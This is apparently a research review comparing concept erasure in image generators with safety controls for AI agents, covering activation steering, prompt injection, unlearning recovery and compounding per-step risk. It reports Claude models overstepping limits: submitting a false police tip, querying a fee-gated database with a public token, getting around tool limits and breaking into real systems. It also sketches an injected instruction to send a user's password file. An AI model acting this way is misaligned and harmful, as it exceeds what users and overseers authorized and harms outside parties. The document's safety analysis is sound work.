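Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, intervened only where an agent picks its next action. Their agents begin each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". The researchers averaged the difference between activations at reasoning headings and at tool headings, and added this average to the model's activations only when it was about to write a heading. They tested five models in a loop of reasoning and tool use, and the table shows four of the results.

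| Model | Questions | Tool calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 1.93 → 0.35 | 51.0% → 48.3% |
| Mistral-Small | Mathematics | 1.55 → 0.13 | 76.0% → 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Current facts | 2.05 → 1.50 | 56.0% → 45.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | Current facts | 1.19 → 1.20 | 59.0% → 47.0% |

Many of the tool calls in mathematics were evidently unnecessary, at least for Llama. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger losses on current facts to the need to look them up. That explanation is incomplete for Mistral-Nemo, which searched as often as before and still lost 12 points. Steering at a single token per step seems to have harmed something besides the choice of tool, perhaps what the model searched for or how it used the answer.

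Averages can hide such harm. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered how models chose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. They intervened only when a classifier predicted a particular kind of mistake. On Phi-3.5, the steering produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions out of 548, but it spoiled 52 of the 93 already correct decisions it acted on. It did much better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it corrected 92 decisions and spoiled 13. Li and Li scored the choices without running any tools, so their results don't show how a spoiled decision would affect the rest of a task.

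Two other studies suggest that errors from repeated steering can accumulate. In *ChainSearch* (2026), steering a model at more points in a chain of reasoning changed more of the final answers, but most of the additional changes were for the worse. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) steered agents towards the action that a probe rated more valuable. This improved results in both a grid world and WebShop, a simulated online shop, but it reduced looping less in WebShop. The probe ranked only about 80% of action pairs correctly there, and the study suggests that the probe's errors may have offset some of the gains over a long task.

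### Waiting for signs of failure

The strongest results on timing come from robots. In *SteerAct*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) steered models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Like a language agent, such a robot cannot take back an action and has to continue from the resulting situation.

SteerAct starts with 24 earlier attempts at a task, labelled as successes or failures. It picks the SAE feature whose activity rises and falls most differently in the two groups. To compare activity, it takes three readings at a time and records which of six possible orders they follow. This distinguishes 1, 3, 5 from 5, 3, 1, which have the same average. During a new attempt, SteerAct waits until it has enough readings to compare with the earlier attempts. It then steers only if the pattern looks more like the failures, using the strength that should bring the pattern closest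 to the successes.

| Tasks | Model | Success without steering | With SteerAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated grippers | π0.5 | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Simulated grippers | Fast-WAM | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| Simulated hands | π0.5 | 62.3% | 71.9% |
| Simulated hands | Fast-WAM | 23.3% | 26.8% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 31.1% | 52.2% |

Each simulation figure covers nine tasks with 200 attempts each, and the method helped in 34 of the 36 pairings of task and model. In the other two, the success rate fell from 7% to 5% and stayed at zero, respectively. The real-robot figures cover 90 attempts across three tasks. The method's gain over no steering in those tests is statistically significant, but its lead over the best rival steering method, which reached 40.0%, is not.

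Zhou and colleagues removed the timing rules on eight further tasks. Success was 23.6% without steering and 36.1% with the full method. It fell to 22.4% without either check on when to steer, and starting after 20 decisions instead gave 24.9%. Nearly all the benefit on these tasks depended on steering at the right moments. The strength of the steering mattered less, as a fixed strength still reached 75.8% on the simulated gripper tasks when the checks were in place.

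A similar method for language agents would need labelled runs of comparable tasks. Such runs are easy to collect for a robot that repeatedly pushes the same cube, but harder for an agent whose next task may be unlike any before it.

### Longer runs

None of these experiments tests a steered language agent over anything close to the hundreds of tool calls a coding agent can make. The conversations last up to 30 turns but involve no tools, and Yap's agent stops after five turns, with replies written in advance. The experiments also don't include compaction, which discards the activations at earlier positions and most of the text. Compaction could end the effect of earlier steering or preserve it in a few sentences of summary.

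Researchers could run the missing test on a coding agent. They would steer it throughout a run of 100 tool calls, steer it for only the first ten, or not steer it at all, and compact the history halfway through every run. After 10, 50 and 100 calls, they would measure the intended behaviour, task success and the number of spoiled decisions. If steering for only the first ten calls still had an effect after compaction, that effect must have persisted through the summary or the files the agent had changed. If the effect lasted only while the vector was on, a developer would have to steer for the whole run and accept any damage that built up.

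## How the threats to an image generator and to an agent differ

Even an intervention that lasted through a whole agent run would protect only against the threats its developers had considered. In most research on concept erasure, the attacker is a user who wants a picture the developer has forbidden, and the attacks differ mainly in what that user can change. UnlearnDiffAtk changes the prompt, textual inversion adds a learned embedding, and fine-tuning changes the weights.

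Agents have such users too, who may want help with a cyberattack or a dangerous virus. An outsider can also plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Even without an attacker, an agent can do harm while working on a legitimate task.

| Who causes the harm | Access | Channel | What counts as failure | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator: a user who wants a forbidden picture | The prompt, sometimes the embeddings | The request | The picture shows the concept | The service can discard the picture before delivery, but can't recall it afterwards |
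| Image generator: someone with a copy of the model | The weights | Fine-tuning or changed activations | The model produces the concept again | No, copies stay in circulation |
| Agent: a user who wants dangerous help | The conversation, and often documents and tools | The request and anything added to it | The agent supplies the knowledge or completes the task | Only if someone stops it before the answer or action |
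| Agent: an outsider who plants instructions | Any text the agent may read | Tool results | The agent follows an instruction outside its user's request | Depends on the action |
| Agent: nobody, beyond the agent itself | The agent's own tools and passwords | Ordinary tool calls | The agent does something nobody authorized | Depends on the action |
| Agent: someone with a copy of the model | The weights and the harness | Fine-tuning, new tools, no filters | The agent regains the ability | No, copies stay in circulation |

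Image generators can also cause harm without an attacker, as when an innocent I2P prompt produces nudity. But the harm is then in the picture, where a classifier can look for it.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model will process as part of a task. It can work because the developer's rules, the user's request and the tool results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label the tool results, but only training teaches the model to give them less authority.

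Suppose a user asks a coding agent to install a software library. The agent opens the installation guide, which lists two commands. Someone has added a third instruction to send the user's configuration file, which contains passwords, to an outside address. An agent that carries out all three steps is using its ability to read a guide and act on it, which is the ability the user was counting on.

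Erasing a concept would help little here, because legitimate work often involves sending files. The developer also can't train the agent to ignore every instruction in a tool result, since the user wanted it to follow the first two. The agent has to work out which instructions fall within the user's request.

In the image studies, the attacker writes the prompt, but in prompt injection the person who writes it is usually the victim of instructions planted in a page the agent reads. One such page can reach every agent that opens it. However, the attacker may have much less access than the image studies assume, with no control over the user's prompt, no view of the activations and perhaps no idea which model will read the page.

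### The same action with and without permission

A developer who wants to keep nudity out of pictures can run a detector on each picture *x* and set a threshold τ:

$$\text{failure}(x) = 1 \quad \text{if } s(x) > \tau$$

The score *s* depends on the picture alone. For an agent's action *a*, such as deleting a folder, the corresponding test needs more information:

$$\text{failure}(a \mid r, h) = 1 \quad \text{if } a \notin A(r, h)$$

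Here *r* is the user's request together with any standing rules, *h* is everything that has happened since, and *A* is the set of actions that *r* and *h* permit. Deleting a folder of old backups is the right action if the user asked the agent to clear them out, but a serious mistake if the user only asked for a list of them, or asked for the deletion and then wrote "wait".

What developers need to control therefore changes from a concept in an output to an action in its circumstances. Suppose an agent deletes 100 folders in a month, 98 of them with permission. A perfect deletion detector would respond all 100 times, so a developer who used it to suppress deletion would prevent two harmful actions and 98 wanted ones. Detecting deletions more accurately can't improve that ratio.

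Whether a picture is acceptable can also depend on facts that aren't visible in it, such as whether a celebrity consented to being depicted or whether a company has a licence to use Spiderman. Research on erasure mostly avoids this problem by treating every appearance of the target concept as a failure. That policy is workable for a public image service, but a similar policy for file deletion would make a coding agent much less useful.

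A model might represent whether an action is permitted. To test this, researchers could compare transcripts that differ only in a sentence granting permission, then check whether the same direction in the activations separates permitted from forbidden deletions, payments and messages. Even if the direction were reliable, a detector built on it would reflect only what the model computed from its context, so if the context were wrong about what was permitted, the detector would probably be wrong too.

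### Claude on real websites

Permission was similarly the issue in several real cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions by its Claude models on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

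Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a Philadelphia police tip form, writing that it had seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The website gave no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

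The instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), so it is debatable whether Claude broke a rule. A detector for invented statements wouldn't have settled that question, because the assignment included inventing content. The same sentences would have been harmless in a test file but became a false report when Claude submitted them to the police.

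Another case shows even more clearly that permission matters. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database with an access token from the agency's public dashboard, without paying the required fee. Agents routinely query databases, and little in the query itself may have looked harmful.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Persistence is a harder target than nudity because users want much of it. An agent persists when it rewrites a failed script, but also when it looks for another way into a database after being denied access. Steering also can't control persistence reliably yet, since Yap's vector for raising it lowered it instead.

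More serious incidents had come to light earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If the instructions had been true, the same commands would have been part of a legitimate exercise.

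The false premise explains only part of what happened. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic judges the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models were only trying to solve their exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

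The police tip did little damage because it went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. That was lucky, because Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, ten weeks after Claude submitted it. An image service can briefly hold a picture while a classifier runs, but a form submitted by an agent has already reached someone else by the time a reviewer reads the transcript.

Anthropic responded mainly by limiting what its agents can reach. It turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, and it is moving internal agents to infrastructure with stronger containment. Its new blocking tools stopped every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases. It is also changing how it trains Claude, although Bot Mutiny reports that the company doesn't consider alignment training enough on its own in the short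 term.

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred.

### Knowledge that returns through the context

When the danger is knowledge, a developer can at least name the target. But an agent can lose knowledge from its weights and get it back from something it reads. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning". If *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the model after unlearning and *x* is a question about the removed knowledge, they argue that a suitable context can make

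$$\hat{M}(\text{context} + x) \approx M(x)$$

In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes "tiger" completely, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can define a new word for a big, striped cat and ask about that. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this but damage the model's concept of a zebra.

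The argument applies even to exact unlearning, which gives the same result as retraining without the unwanted data. A model trained without data on tigers can still reason about one that a user describes. No edit to the weights can do better than exact unlearning, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect filters to have limits too, because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context, and a malicious user may learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

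*UnUnlearning* argues its case without measurements, but later experiments support it. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, found that filtered models could still use dangerous biology information provided in their context. When Chen and colleagues tested unlearned models with tools, the models scored close to agents built on the original model, so unlearning had changed fairly little for someone using the complete agent.

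Memory has a similar effect. Lin and colleagues tested three unlearning methods with 200 questions about material the model was supposed to forget and 3,800 about material it was supposed to keep. Giving the agent persistent memory helped it retain the material it was supposed to keep, but also restored access to the rest. A developer who edits the weights to remove information may therefore also have to search the agent's memory for it.

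How much this matters depends on who has the missing information. A user who must paste in a complete procedure gains little from the model beyond help in following it. The risk is greater when the model can work out the rest from a short definition, or when the agent can find the missing document with its own search tool, in which case the user needn't know what was missing.

The image experiment most similar to a language model reading a document is diffusion completion, in which an edited model finishes a picture that the original model began. In both cases the missing part comes from outside the model's weights. But the half-finished picture already contains much of the unwanted result, while a document can supply just the premises, which the language model combines into something the document doesn't contain.

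An image generator that accepts reference pictures would be a closer parallel. A user could show it three paintings by an artist whose style the developer had erased and ask for a harbour painted the same way. If the generator succeeded, the developer would face the problem that Shumailov and colleagues describe, except that the user would have supplied examples of a style instead of definitions. Erasure tests that use only written prompts would miss this problem.

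### A small risk at every step

Agents also take many actions, and even a small chance of failure at each can become large over a run. If each of *n* steps fails independently with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the risk for the whole run at 1%, the developer would have to reduce the chance of failure at each step to about 0.01%.

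The chance of at least one failure also grows with repeated use of an image service, since a user can request 100 pictures. But the service can check each picture separately, and a bad one needn't become part of the next request. An agent's mistake stays in its context or files. If the agent deletes the wrong folder at step 12 of 100, the remaining 88 steps start with that folder missing.

Real steps aren't independent, so the 63% figure isn't a forecast. In each row below, 1% of all steps fail on average.

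| How the failures occur | 100-step runs with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Every step has an independent 1% chance | 63% |
| In one run out of ten, each step has a 10% chance, and the other runs are safe | 10% |
| In one run out of a hundred, every step fails | 1% |
| Every run contains exactly one step that the agent always gets wrong | 100% |

An agent uses the same weights and much of the same context at every step, so its failures cluster in some runs. If it misreads its permissions at step 3, it will probably misread them again at step 40. Clustering leaves more runs with no failures but makes the bad runs worse.

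In the opposite pattern, the danger is concentrated in one kind of step. An agent might read files safely 99 times but always send the final upload to the wrong place. The risk can also rise during a run. Once every permitted way of reaching a database has failed, an agent has only forbidden ones left. The cases Anthropic calls persistence seem to fit this description.

Some steps also repair earlier ones, much as language models sometimes correct answers that steering has derailed. An agent can fix a faulty draft this way, but it can't take back a sent message. Attackers who plant instructions choose which steps to target rather than sampling them at random, and they can revise a web page until agents obey it. A 1% failure rate on ordinary pages is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will fail on such a page.

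Failure rates would be more useful if they were measured per completed task rather than per step, and if reversible and irreversible failures were counted separately. In a 100-step run with one irreversible step, requiring the user's approval for that step could prevent more harm than halving the error rate on the other 99.

### Threats that match

The threats to image generators and agents differ least when a developer releases the model's weights. A company that hosts an agent can restrict its tools, filter its documents and require approval for dangerous actions. Anyone who downloads the model can build a harness with none of these protections, just as anyone who downloads an image generator can remove a filter on its output. Only protection built into the weights is released with the model, and an attacker can try to undo it in private with no time limit.

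Image results apply quite directly here. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) tests whether a few pictures are enough to restore an erased concept to a diffusion model. Its method, MemoRa, works backwards from each picture through the denoising process to find a path by which the edited model could produce it, then trains a low-rank adapter to bring the concept back. The restored concept closely matched its original appearance.

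Some of what MemoRa restores may come from the new pictures, as with other recovery tests. This matters little in practice to someone releasing weights, because if a few pictures and a small adapter are enough, the release gives people the concept whether it was hidden in the weights or merely easy to relearn. Brief fine-tuning also brought back hazardous biology knowledge in most of the edited language models that Che and colleagues tested. In both fields, a developer planning a release should fine-tune the edited model first and judge it by how much effort it takes to recover what was removed.

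The match is also good when a user asks a model, without tools, for specific dangerous knowledge. Then the developer has a target it can describe and an output it can score, as with a forbidden picture. Several image findings become useful warnings:

- Erasing "nudity" left related words such as "erotic" much less affected, so a test about a pathogen should include its other names, other languages and indirect descriptions.
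- Models that resisted hostile prompts often failed under TINA+, so a test should use several kinds of attack.
- Robust methods sometimes damaged unrelated concepts, so a low score on dangerous questions means little without tests of neighbouring subjects such as ordinary virology.

Filtering the training data fits both of these threats. O'Brien and colleagues designed their filter for open-weight models and report that it complements circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests. They also built a test with open-book and closed-book versions. A much higher score on the open-book version would mean that the model lacks the knowledge but can use it when someone supplies it.

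Agents can usually look things up while they work, so removing dangerous knowledge from a model's weights protects most when that knowledge is specific and hard to find elsewhere. It offers almost no protection against a planted instruction to send a file, because following that instruction requires no dangerous knowledge.
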